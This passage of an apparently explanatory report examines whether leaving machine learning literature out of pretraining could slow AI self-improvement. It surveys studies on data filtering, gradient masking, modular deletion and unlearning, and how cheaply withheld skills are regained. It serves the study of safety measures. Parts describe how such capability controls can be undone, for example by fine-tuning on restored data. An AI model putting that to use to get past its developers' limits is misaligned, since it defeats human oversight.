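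Zhao and colleagues then replaced some of the mathematics with examples that lay out each step of a derivation. The amount of mathematics stayed the same, but average performance on it rose by 17.56 percent. The gains came on hard problems, and GSM8K scores fell by 6.29 percent. Machine learning papers and tutorials often combine equations, explanation and code, so they could plausibly teach structured reasoning too, as could similar material from physics, statistics or economics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such text might help with experimental design, but they didn't test this.

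Mathematics and code also seem to help each other in fine-tuning. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, used influence functions to find which worked examples improved a model's answers. Hard mathematics problems helped with both mathematics and programming, while easy programming problems helped most with programming. When the researchers adjusted the training mix based on these findings, accuracy on a programming benchmark rose from 33.8 to 35.3 percent. Accuracy on AIME24, a mathematics competition, doubled from 10 to 20 percent, but the exam is short, so this amounts to only a few more problems.

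Kou and colleagues also found that both subjects benefited from solutions that tried another approach after reaching the right answer, a habit other researchers had dismissed as overthinking. When a model runs an experiment, the same habit might lead it to question a result that looks good.

A model can even benefit from training on text with no factual content. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learned language, code and mathematics better after training on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms. An earlier study, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), found that particular types of sequence improved particular abilities. A filter based on subject would not catch this material, because it has no subject. However, choosing a good experiment takes much more than manipulating symbols, and the studies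 don't show how much such training helps with it.

### Practice on scored tasks

Reinforcement learning could give a model research skill without any papers. For example, a model might make eight attempts to repair a fault in some training code, with a program scoring each attempt 1 if the repaired code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. If two attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25.

GRPO, a widely used method, compares each attempt's score with its group's average. Here the two successes are 0.75 above the average and the six failures are 0.25 below it. GRPO rescales these differences and adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. It repeats this thousands of times on different problems.

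If all eight attempts fail, none of them is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. It has to succeed occasionally before practice can help. A graded score makes this easier. For example, in a task that rewards faster training code, even a 5 percent speed-up scores higher than none.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new ability or just brings out what a model learned in pretraining. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The original model solved 23.5 percent of them on a single sampled attempt, and all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Short training had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, though longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

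Other researchers have recovered much of the benefit without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a different way of choosing a base model's output that roughly matched GRPO on mathematics, programming and science questions. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), fixing just the first two tokens of a response brought a base model close to its trained counterpart. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so.

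*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports contrary evidence from controlled experiments, in which reinforcement learning let models solve problems they had failed even with 128 attempts. This happened only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do. That could explain the disagreement, since pretraining already covers mathematics and programming so well that practice has little left to add. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still calls the question unresolved.

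A model that had never seen machine learning literature might meet both conditions. Its pretraining would have covered the subject lightly, and its programming ability could be just enough for simple machine learning tasks. Practice might then improve it more than it would improve a model that had read the literature. If reinforcement learning only brings out existing ability, practice would still improve the general debugging and testing skills the model had learned from other subjects, but it couldn't teach patterns found only in machine learning.

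This dispute may matter less than it seems for limiting self-improvement. An ability that appears once in 64 attempts is of little use unless someone can tell which attempt worked. In much of machine learning, a developer can find out by running a test suite and timing the code. The developer could run all 64 attempts, keep the best one, and later train the model to produce it more often.

### What a developer would have to withhold

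The table lists the likely sources of each part of research skill and what else would get worse if a developer withheld them all. It combines these studies with a judgment about what each kind of work involves, because nobody has traced the parts separately to their training data.

| Part of research | Likely sources | Ordinary usefulness at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling results | Machine learning literature | Little outside the field |
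| Concepts and vocabulary | Machine learning literature, calculus, statistics, numerical optimization | Statistics and engineering |
| Implementation | Published machine learning code, other code, programming tasks | Most programming |
| Experimental design | Accounts of experiments in any science, statistics | Statistics, medicine, laboratory science |
| Debugging | Explained code, bug reports, programming tasks | Software maintenance |
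| Forming hypotheses | Machine learning literature, mathematics, physics | Scientific explanation and modeling |
| Judging ideas | Machine learning literature, private records of past runs, practice on training runs | Little, if only machine learning tasks are withheld |

Withholding the literature alone would probably limit a model's recall and some of its specialist vocabulary. To limit its judgment too, the developer would have to withhold scored machine learning tasks. Most users would lose relatively little, because they never ask a model to train another one. The loss would be greater for the biologists and economists who use machine learning in their own work, and for safety researchers who want help studying models.

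Experimental design and debugging would be harder to remove, because so much of the other training data supports them. A developer would have to remove explained code, statistics and accounts of experiments across the sciences. Some of the damage would be hard to predict. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, including mathematics in pretraining improved results on CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, by 37.11 percent, so a model trained without mathematics would also be a worse programmer. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a large collection of science-focused PDFs made long-context support possible in the open Olmo 3 models. Removing scientific papers could therefore leave a model less able to work through any long document, such as a contract or a patient's medical history.

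## What models lose when a subject is filtered out of their training

Several teams have trained language models from scratch with one subject left out, which is the most direct way to find out what a model loses. They left out hazardous biology, medicine and a few other subjects, but none left out machine learning. Their main aim was to see whether a developer could keep dangerous knowledge away from people who might misuse it. Most of their tests measured recall, though a few results are also relevant to skill.

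### Hazardous biology, with and without the source

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them ignorant of biology relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. This removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to readmit flagged documents that looked harmless. They compared the filtered models with an unfiltered model of the same design, trained on the same number of tokens.

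The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on which random guessing scores 25 percent. On the 868 questions that were hardest to guess, the unfiltered model scored 42.97 percent, the strictly filtered model 35.37 percent and the mildly filtered model 33.99 percent. The researchers also gave the models questions without the list of options and compared the probability each model assigned to each answer on its own. On this harder version, the unfiltered model scored 36.34 percent and the strictly filtered model 24.44 percent, which is no better than chance.

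Other abilities barely changed. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the score fell from 44.92 to 43.21 percent with the strict filter and to 44.82 percent with the mild one. Scores on two tests of common sense moved by less than a point. These results give little support to the objection that withholding machine learning papers deprives a model of the dense, carefully argued text it needs to reason well. However, the mild filter replaced what it removed with other scientific documents, so that model still trained on nearly as much scientific prose.

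The next experiment comes closest to separating recall from skill. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of papers on the withheld subject. A specialist should be able to answer each question from memory, while anyone else should find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, reports in a shorter account, *Deep Ignorance*, that the filtered model scored near chance without the abstract but, when given it, scored almost as well as the unfiltered model.

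The abstract gave the model only facts. If filtering had also destroyed the model's ability to follow biological prose or connect a question to the relevant sentence, the abstract would have helped much less. So the filtered model seems to have lost mainly the facts and kept its ability to use them. The test could also have shown the opposite, since models that had undergone circuit breaking (further training that scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen subject) did poorly even when given the answer.

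The open-book test required very little skill, because the researchers had asked for questions that the abstract would make trivial. Answering them took reading comprehension, but a biologist also has to notice when a conclusion doesn't follow from the data, or plan the next experiment. An equivalent test in machine learning would be to give the model a page that names the cause of a sudden jump in a training run's loss, then ask what the cause was. A model could pass that test and still be unable to find the cause of a jump that nobody had explained.

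### Why multiple-choice scores can't settle the matter

A multiple-choice score mixes knowledge, reasoning and guessing. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest option scores 46 percent, and three other language models that saw only the options scored between 50 and 55 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore set aside the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly and relied on the other 868. On the guessable questions, the strictly filtered model still scored 49.14 percent, compared with 73.33 percent for the unfiltered one.

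The researchers ruled out one explanation for the lower scores, that the filter had removed practice with this kind of exam. They trained the unfiltered model and the mildly filtered one on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points, so the gap remained.

In a failed experiment from the same work, the researchers had a model rewrite the hazardous papers with false content, then trained filtered models on the result. They expected these models to know even less, but the models' scores often went up. False statements can't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspected that exposure to biological vocabulary had made it easier to exploit patterns in the answer options. If so, some of the original drop in scores after filtering may also reflect lost familiarity with the words.

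A cleaner multiple-choice test still wouldn't show whether filtering limits a model's research skill or only its recall. A model may answer wrong because it lacks a fact or because it can't reason from the facts it has, and the score is the same either way. Multiple-choice tests also leave out most of what a researcher does, since someone else has already chosen the question and narrowed the possible answers to four.

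### Medicine, token by token

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed a much broader subject, medicine, and had their models write answers as well as choose them. They filtered single tokens because knowledge of a subject is often scattered through documents about other things. For example, GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. A developer who filters whole documents must either drop every one that contains a medical phrase, losing a lot of harmless text, or let some medicine through.

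Researchers trained a classifier to mark medical tokens in educational web pages. In one version of the method, the model could read the marked tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, the researchers replaced the marked tokens with a blank placeholder, so the model never saw them. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

To express the damage, Rathi and Radford converted it into compute. Suppose unfiltered models reach a loss of 3.0 on medical text with one unit of compute and 2.5 with 100 units. If a filtered model trained with 100 units only gets down to 3.0, it has done as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the compute, and its slowdown is 100. (These figures are invented.) In general,

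slowdown = C / C′

where C is the compute spent on the filtered model and C′ is the compute with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss.

For the largest model, the slowdown on medical text was more than 7,000-fold when placeholders replaced the medical tokens, and about 30-fold when the filter dropped whole documents. The larger figure calls for some caution because it probably depends on extending the unfiltered curve well below the smallest model trained. The models spanned about two orders of magnitude in compute, and 7,000 is nearly four. The figure also doesn't mean that 7,000 times as much compute would let the filtered model catch up, since extra compute can't supply the missing text.

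The slowdown grew with model size. The filtered models still improved at medical text as they got larger, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so the gap between them widened. A large filtered model could still match a small unfiltered one, which matters if the aim is to keep a model below a fixed level of ability.

The largest models trained with token filtering did slightly worse on biology, which Rathi and Radford wanted to preserve, but no worse on the rest of science or on other subjects. When they compared filters that reduced performance on medicine equally, filtering tokens harmed biology less than filtering documents did.

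On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded the models' free-form answers to common health questions. It rated models trained with token filtering about a tenth as good as the unfiltered model on correctness and about a quarter as good on relevance and coherence. Their replies to non-medical instructions were about as good as the unfiltered model's.

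Some of the replies suggest that the models had lost more than facts. The models used medical words but almost always misused them. One reply described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". Other replies were fluent but completely false. A model that can't tell a cyst from a bacterium lacks concepts as well as results, so a page of findings in the prompt might not help it much.

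The models in *Deep Ignorance* could probably use an abstract so easily partly because they had lost only a narrow part of biology and still had the concepts needed to read about it. Rathi and Radford removed a whole field, medicine. They didn't repeat the open-book test, so nobody knows how well their models would have done with a medical textbook in the prompt. But the contrast suggests that whether a model can make up for missing knowledge by reading a summary depends on how broad the filter was. A model trained without machine learning papers would still know calculus, statistics and programming, unless the filter removed those too, so it would be closer to the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

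The medical models could also roughly recognize the subject they knew little about. A simple classifier using their internal activity could separate medical from other text nearly as well as with an unfiltered model, but it was poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. After training to refuse health questions, the model that had seen only placeholders refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. An assistant without machine learning literature might similarly recognize an unfamiliar subject and look it up, though it might not know which part to look up.

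Rathi and Radford note that existing tests of this kind mostly measure knowledge rather than capability. Their filter has the same bias because it picks out tokens about medicine regardless of how they affect a model's abilities. A passage that uses a broken engine to teach careful diagnosis would pass through the filter.

### Confining a subject to part of the network

A developer can also train a model on everything but direct what it learns about one subject into weights that are easy to delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this with biology in a model of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved for biology one of the 32 attention heads (which carry information between tokens) and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token separately.

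When the model trained on a biology article, it used the whole network to make predictions, but only the reserved weights changed. The researchers switched the reserved weights off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them, and trained on the remaining articles as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. They call the method selective gradient masking because it blocks the gradients that would otherwise spread knowledge of biology through the network.

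The method still works well when there are labeling mistakes. In a separate test with English and Spanish children's stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unmarked. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Once the reserved weights began to specialize in Spanish, even unmarked Spanish text changed mainly those weights.

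Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which contain a good deal of biology. The table gives each method's compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
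|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Some penalties are negative because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models spent more of those steps on history, geography and culture.

The middle column best shows what else a filter damages. The weak filter's 7 percent penalty is spillover, since that filter left the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment in place and the model still got slightly worse at those subjects. The stronger filter's 67 percent mostly reflects the removal of those articles, which raised the biology penalty only from 95 to 96 percent. Masking falls between the two at 38 percent because it let the model learn from the neighboring subjects but seems to have removed some of what they share with biology.

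Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a related method called GRAM, which trains a separate module for each sensitive subject. They added a small module to every layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. When the model trained on a virology paper, the virology module always changed, but the shared weights changed only half the time. Deleting a module after training removes its subject, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of the four modules.

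In a model with 800 million weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out from the start. Performance on the general data, which still included other scientific papers and code in other languages, fell little. This is only weak evidence that neighboring subjects were unharmed, because an average over so much general text could hide a loss in, say, immunology. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the work, a collaboration with the company AE Studio, as early research that Anthropic has not applied to any of its production models.

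Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the gap on the removed subjects again widened as the models grew. They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning general features of language, which it can learn equally well from other text. A larger model has already learned those features, so more of its further improvement must come from the subject's own documents. If they are right, any subject with a lot of content of its own should show the growing slowdown seen in the medical experiment.

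Models lose very little when some subjects are filtered out. In an earlier test with a tiny model and children's stories, Roland and colleagues removed all the stories on certain topics, including having to meet a deadline. The filtered model still predicted deadline stories as well as an ordinary model 65 percent of the way through training. The corresponding figure for biology on Wikipedia was about 5 percent, though the measures aren't quite the same. The story model evidently learned most of what it needed for deadline stories from the other stories, whereas the Wikipedia model learned very little biology from articles on history and culture.

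Both teams measured only how well their models predicted text. Cybersecurity and Lisp are the subjects closest to machine learning in these experiments, but nobody asked the models to find a security flaw or write a working Lisp program. A model can predict papers on a subject badly because it doesn't know the names and numbers in them or because it can't follow the arguments. Both problems raise the loss, so the loss alone can't distinguish between them.

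### How machine learning differs from these subjects

Machine learning probably contains parts of both kinds. Its empirical results, such as which optimizer suits which model, resemble medical knowledge, while debugging numerical code is more like the deadline story. Filtering out machine learning literature would therefore remove far more of the results than of the debugging skill.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and fails on general tendencies that don't require such knowledge, such as a readiness to produce abusive text. They didn't discuss research skill, which doesn't fit neatly into either category. But one part of it, the habit of changing one thing at a time, isn't specific to a small set of documents, so by their reasoning a filter should have trouble removing it.

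A developer could respond with a stricter filter, as Shilov and colleagues did when they removed medicine and chemistry along with biology. The equivalent for machine learning would be to remove much of mathematics and programming, which would make the model much worse at ordinary work. Anthropic raises the possibility that some capabilities are so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, and machine learning is a plausible example.

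Even the literature would be hard to identify. Many of the terms on the hazardous biology list were names of viruses, genes and laboratory materials that rarely appear elsewhere, yet only 44 percent of the documents it flagged in one test set belonged to the target subject. Machine learning, by contrast, borrows many of its terms. "Attention" is also a topic in psychology, "gradient" is used in calculus and geography, and "training" appears in articles about sport. A classifier that takes context into account would do better than a list, but when Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering noticeably less effective. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half of their training data, a filtered model predicted text on the supposedly missing subjects as well as an ordinary model did after 85 percent of its training.

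The filtered models also could not experiment in any of these tests, whereas a model working on machine learning can often run its code and correct a wrong guess. Lower accuracy on first answers may therefore exaggerate what a model loses on tasks with quick feedback. But feedback only helps a model that can interpret it. A model as confused about loss curves as the medical models were about cysts might learn little from many experiments.

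The size of the models limits all of this evidence. Rathi and Radford found that medical exams could show an effect of filtering only at their largest model size, because smaller models did badly even when unfiltered. The problem is much worse for research. None of these models, filtered or not, could plan and carry out a useful machine learning experiment, so no filter could have removed that ability. Testing whether filtering removes research skill would require models large enough to have it, and those would be expensive to train. O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 computing contract for their pretraining runs, and their models had only 6.9 billion weights.

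## How long withholding delays a skill and what it costs to regain

Testing research skill takes a large model, but even a small one can learn to get a king out of check in chess. Researchers can withhold the training data for a narrow skill like this, see how much of the skill the model learns anyway, and then restore the data. Such experiments can help measure whether withholding only delays a skill, though they can't show what a model would lose without machine learning literature.

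Delay can mean the extra general training a model needs to reach the same competence without the subject's own data, the amount of that data it needs once a developer returns it, or the calendar time until someone rediscovers the withheld techniques. A filter might cause a long delay in one sense and a short one in another. Marosi and Antal measured the extra training and the returned data, but not the time to rediscovery. Their preprint dates from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

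### Withholding a single skill

Marosi and Antal trained models on online chess games to predict each next move. In about 7 percent of positions, the player to move is in check and must get out of it. They removed the replies to check from the training loss, so the model still saw these moves as part of each game but was not trained to predict them. Rathi and Radford did the same with medical words in one version of their filter. By leaving a chosen share of the replies in the loss, Marosi and Antal could also imitate a filter that misses some of its targets.

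Competence here is the probability that a model gave to legal escapes, divided by the total probability it gave to legal escapes and to moves that left the king in danger.

A better chess model will probably handle check better too, regardless of its training on check. Marosi and Antal therefore compared models at equal background loss, which measures how badly a model predicts everything outside the withheld replies. Loss is given in nats, which are units based on natural logarithms. At a loss of 2.8 nats, the model typically gives the actual next move a probability of about 6 percent, and at 1.85 nats, about 16 percent. If two models have the same background loss but one handles check worse, the missing replies are the likely reason. Removing the same number of randomly chosen moves from the loss had no such effect.

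### How far behind the model falls

Suppose a share f of the replies stays in the loss. Marosi and Antal assume that the model's prediction mixes what those replies teach with what the rest of the games teach. For a particular position, this gives

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Here the odds are the probability of a legal escape divided by the probability of a move that leaves the king in danger. Odds(1) are the odds for a model trained on all the replies, and odds(0) are the odds for a model trained on none, at the same background loss.

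Corpus support, written τ, is how much the rest of the training data teaches of the skill, relative to what the skill's own examples add. It satisfies τ/(1 + τ) = odds(0)/odds(1), so a τ of 0.15 means that the fully deprived model has 13 percent of the fully trained model's odds. Dividing the equation for odds(f) by odds(1) and taking logarithms gives the deficit:

change in log odds = ln((f + τ) / (1 + τ))

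In chess, τ fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats to about 0.015 at 1.85 nats. The table gives the deficit at both points.

| Corpus support | No replies kept (f = 0) | A tenth of replies kept (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.15, weaker model | −2.04 | −1.53 |
| τ = 0.015, stronger model | −4.21 | −2.18 |

At a position where the fully trained model has odds of 20 to 1 (95 percent), a change of −2.04 in log-odds leaves the deprived model with odds of 2.6 to 1 (72 percent).

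These figures are for single positions. The deficit over all positions together is smaller, because some positions are so easy or so hard that a change in the log odds barely affects the probability. In chess, the overall deficit was about 0.55 to 0.67 times the single-position figure, so −4.21 becomes roughly −2.3 to −2.8.

The table also shows that letting a tenth of the replies through the filter reduces the deficit by a quarter for the weaker model and by nearly half for the stronger one. The reduction is larger for the stronger model because the rest of the data now teaches so little of the skill by comparison. This matters for machine learning literature because it would be hard to identify all of it.

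The formula predicted the deficits of 15 partly deprived chess models with a typical error of 0.04 in log odds, and Marosi and Antal didn't adjust anything to make it fit. It also worked fairly well for a model with 7 billion weights recalling the capitals of countries, with a typical error of 0.14. For six skills in Othello, molecular strings, nested brackets and web text, the errors ranged from 0.26 to 1.7 unless the researchers fitted the formula to each skill. These experiments support the general pattern well, but a guessed value of τ for machine learning would not give a reliable prediction.

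### How much more general training it needs

When only a tenth of the replies were kept, chess models' background loss had to fall by a further 0.29 to 0.49 nats before they reached a given level of competence. The delay was almost the same for models with 9.7 million weights and models with 3 billion, so a developer could estimate it for a large model by testing small ones. Marosi and Antal did this successfully for chess and for six skills in web text. For the web-text skills, they predicted the delay at 7 billion weights from models with up to 1 billion.

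Improving by a few tenths of a nat can take a lot of training. One chess model with 64 million weights reached 2.21 nats after 97 million tokens, 1.88 nats after 193 million and 1.62 nats after 644 million. Doubling the text gave an improvement of 0.33 nats, and then more than tripling it gave only another 0.26. A delay that stays constant in nats may therefore get longer in tokens as a model improves.

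A filter that catches everything may do more than delay a skill. When Marosi and Antal gave the data back, the chess models trained on none of the replies had a competence between 0.32 and 0.50. The researchers counted the skill as learned at 0.70 or above, and general training alone had not brought any of these models close to that.

### What the deprived models learned anyway

A model might learn from replies it reads but never has to predict, so Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games without any checks. They then showed these models the first check in each of a set of new games. When there were several legal replies, the one the model rated highest matched the move played 65 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 68 to 71 percent for fully trained models and an expected 29 percent for choosing at random.

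However, the deprived models gave legal moves only 45 to 52 percent of their probability, compared with 85 to 91 percent for the fully trained ones. They ranked the legal replies well but hadn't properly learned that a check requires a reply. In a similar test, a model that had the replies in its input but wasn't trained on them gave 48 percent of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check. After Marosi and Antal put the replies back into training, the first million tokens moved about a third of the model's probability away from such moves without changing its ranking of the legal replies.

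In chess, then, the withheld data mostly supplied a rule, while the model had learned judgment from other positions. A model without machine learning literature might similarly design sensible experiments but break rules it had never seen. For example, it might not know that a comparison of two training methods can mislead when only one has a tuned learning rate. But an ordinary chess position resembles a position in check far more closely than a physics experiment resembles a training run, so the rest of the data may help less with machine learning.

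Corpus support for handling check depended heavily on closely related examples. It fell by 63 percent when the researchers stopped training models on other positions in which a careless move would expose the king. It fell by 19 or 33 percent when they removed random groups of positions, depending on how many they removed.

The other result is that a model needed returned examples of each kind of reply to check, even within this one small skill. The model had seen no checks before it trained on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player can't block. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57 to 90 percent in new positions of that kind. Where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39 to 35 percent, the same change as after training on ordinary moves.

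### The cost of regaining a skill

The amount of text a model needs to learn a withheld skill, once the withheld data are restored to its training, is expressed as a share of what a new model of the same size would need from scratch. In chess, Marosi and Antal counted the skill of responding to check as learned when the model assigned 60 percent of its probability to legal replies.

The cost of regaining the skill fell steeply as the deprived models improved at the rest of chess. For models with 64 million weights, the cost was 11 percent when the replies were returned after 97 million tokens of training, 0.9 percent after 193 million, and 0.25 percent after 644 million. Across all the chess models, the lowest costs were between 0.10 and 0.78 percent, or 3.1 to 7.5 percent including a short warm-up needed to restart training.

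The deprived models might have learned any new rule quickly by this stage, even one unrelated to chess. To test this, Marosi and Antal made a control rule by replacing every move with another according to one fixed scramble, so the "correct" reply to check was consistent but meaningless. New models learned the true rule and the scrambled rule equally fast. The deprived models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much text to learn the scrambled rule as the true one, so a large part of the saving came from what they already knew about chess.

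A deprived model's own score poorly predicted how much training it needed to acquire the skill. Among models that still scored close to the minimum, ranking by score put only 53 percent of pairs in the right order of training needed, barely better than guessing. Ranking by the competence of a fully trained model at the same background loss gave the right order for 85 percent of pairs. For every unit of log odds by which the fully trained model exceeded the target, the training needed fell about tenfold in chess and web text and about fourfold in molecular strings. A developer whose tests show that a filtered model knows almost nothing about machine learning may therefore have learned very little about how fast it could catch up.

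The pattern also appeared when the researchers tested two models of 7 billion weights on recalling capitals. As training went on, the text needed to reach the target, as a share of the text needed from scratch, fell from 15 to 11 to 1.8 percent for one model and from 22 to 12 to 1.1 percent for the other. When the researchers returned the data earlier than that, neither model reached the target, even with more than a third of the text needed from scratch.

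Naming a capital and escaping check in chess are narrow tasks with answers a computer can verify. Research skill combines many abilities, some of which take weeks to demonstrate. The effort needed to regain it might fall more slowly, or might not fall until models were much better at everything else.

### A programming language withheld from a larger model

The experiment closest to machine learning used Rust, a programming language. Marosi and Antal removed 97 percent of the Rust documents from a training set, then trained a model with 7 billion weights on the remaining text. It correctly predicted 52 percent of Rust-specific terms in new documents, compared with 76 percent for a model trained on unfiltered text.

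They then continued training the filtered model on unfiltered text. It closed half the gap in term accuracy after 9.4 million tokens, which is 2.1 percent of the 450 million that the unfiltered model had needed from scratch to reach the same accuracy. But the filtered model had a head start because some Rust had slipped through the filter. If we count all the Rust each model had read, the figure rises to 28 percent.

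The researchers also had the models write Rust functions for 212 tasks, with ten attempts at each. Before the researchers restored the Rust documents, 18 percent of the filtered model's attempts compiled, meaning they were accepted as valid programs, compared with 45 percent of the unfiltered model's. After 126 million tokens of unfiltered text, the filtered model had closed more than three quarters of the gap in term accuracy, but only about 20 percent of its attempts compiled. That figure reached 37 percent after 500 million tokens, when the unfiltered model, which had continued training on the same text, was at 41 percent.

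The model regained the vocabulary of Rust long before it could write valid programs again. This suggests that recall may return faster than skill. If so, testing only recall would make a filter look easier to undo than it is. But the delay could also be due to how skill was measured. A program with a single serious mistake fails to compile, so a model might have to learn most of the language before its compile rate rises at all.

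The filtered model's final compile rate was nearly as high as the unfiltered model's, though it had trained on only about 1.4 million tokens of Rust, roughly a seventh as many. It had presumably learned much of what it needed from other programming languages. But this was a single training run, and neither model wrote working programs reliably. Even the unfiltered model's programs passed the hidden tests only 7 to 8 percent of the time.

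Marosi and Antal repeated the term test with twelve smaller models, each trained without Rust, astronomy or Chinese documents. Eleven of them closed half the gap with 1.9 to 7.5 percent as many tokens on the withheld subject as an unfiltered model needed. This percentage did not fall as the models got larger, so the evidence that larger models need a smaller share of the data to regain what was withheld is stronger for single skills than for whole subjects.

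### A wider gap that takes less to close

As models improve, the deficit grows, but removing it takes less training. In chess, as background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats, the fully trained models' overall odds of escaping check legally grew fivefold, while the deprived models' odds grew only 1.5-fold. The gap widened because the fully trained models kept learning from the replies to check. But the deprived models were still getting better at tracking the pieces and predicting sensible moves, which is most of what handling check requires, so they had less left to learn.

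Marosi and Antal found direct evidence of this in the weights. They recorded how the returned replies changed a model's weights at one point in training, then added the same change to saved copies from later in the same run, with no further training. In models with 64 million weights, a change equal to 1.5 percent of the weights' overall size raised the probability of legal replies to about 60 percent in every later copy. Earlier copies gained less. The models therefore needed only a small change, and they benefited more from it when they were better at the rest of chess.

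People who want to slow AI progress by withholding literature can point out that a model without it falls further behind an unfiltered model as both improve. Critics can reply that a better model needs less of the literature to catch up. Which result matters more depends on whether anyone gives the model the literature.

Other evidence for the widening deficit is strong. Rathi and Radford found it in medicine, and Roland and colleagues found it in cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found it in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting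 the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but just as much on other proteins.

It is less certain that larger filtered models need a smaller share of their pretraining data to recover. Rathi and Radford found that they do, but Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite when they measured how well their models predicted viral sequences. Their larger models learned faster from the returned sequences, but they also had a bigger gap to close, which outweighed the faster learning.

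Part of the disagreement with Marosi and Antal may come from the different targets. Their chess models had to reach a fixed level of competence, whereas each protein model had to match an unfiltered model of its own size, a target that rises as models grow. This can't be the whole explanation, because Rathi and Radford also used the unfiltered model as their target. A developer who wants to limit self-improvement might care about a fixed level if models that reach it can speed up AI research, or about matching the unfiltered model if the concern is keeping up with competitors who don't filter.

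### Never taught or taught and removed

How much training a model needs to gain a withheld skill also depends on how the developer withheld it. Marosi and Antal compared chess models that had never trained on replies to check with models that had learned the skill and then lost it, either through further training without those replies or through unlearning. Starting from the same performance, the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as much text to learn the skill as the models that had once had it.

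Some of the unlearned models recovered without any replies. When ordinary chess training resumed, models that had undergone one kind of unlearning returned to a competence of 0.81 to 0.91 within 12 training steps, while the competence of the never-taught models changed by less than 0.03. The skill had apparently survived in some form in the unlearned models, and training on other positions was enough to bring it back.

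Shilov and colleagues found a similar difference in their biology experiment. A strictly filtered model needed 92 million tokens of biology to recover, about seven times the 13 million that an unlearned model needed. Withholding doesn't always have this advantage. For matching verbs to their subjects in web text, Marosi and Antal's never-taught models needed between 0.8 and 2.7 times as much text as the others, partly because the attempts at removal had never lowered the skill to the never-taught level.

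Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medicine throughout pretraining in models with up to 1 billion weights. Relearning it then took more than twice as much training as it did after filtering alone. If the same holds for machine learning, the strongest version of the proposal would make the subject harder to relearn than leaving out the papers would.

### When someone has to return the data

People with access to a model's weights could easily train it on the withheld machine learning literature, because most of that literature is public, and doing so would probably be cheap. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model's performance for less than $80 of computing time. They estimate that someone who already had a suitable dataset could undo the biology filter in O'Brien and colleagues' models for less than $100. Restoring a larger model would cost more, but hardly enough to stop a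 developer that can afford to train one.

A model that has to advance the field without the literature faces a harder task than the models in these experiments, which all learned from correct answers supplied by the researchers. A chess model trained on thousands of good replies to check doesn't have to discover what a good reply is. A model trying to rediscover a machine learning technique would have to think of it, then run experiments to find out whether it worked. Nobody can calculate how long that would take from the amount of training needed to learn the technique from a textbook.

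## The argument that withheld techniques would be rediscovered

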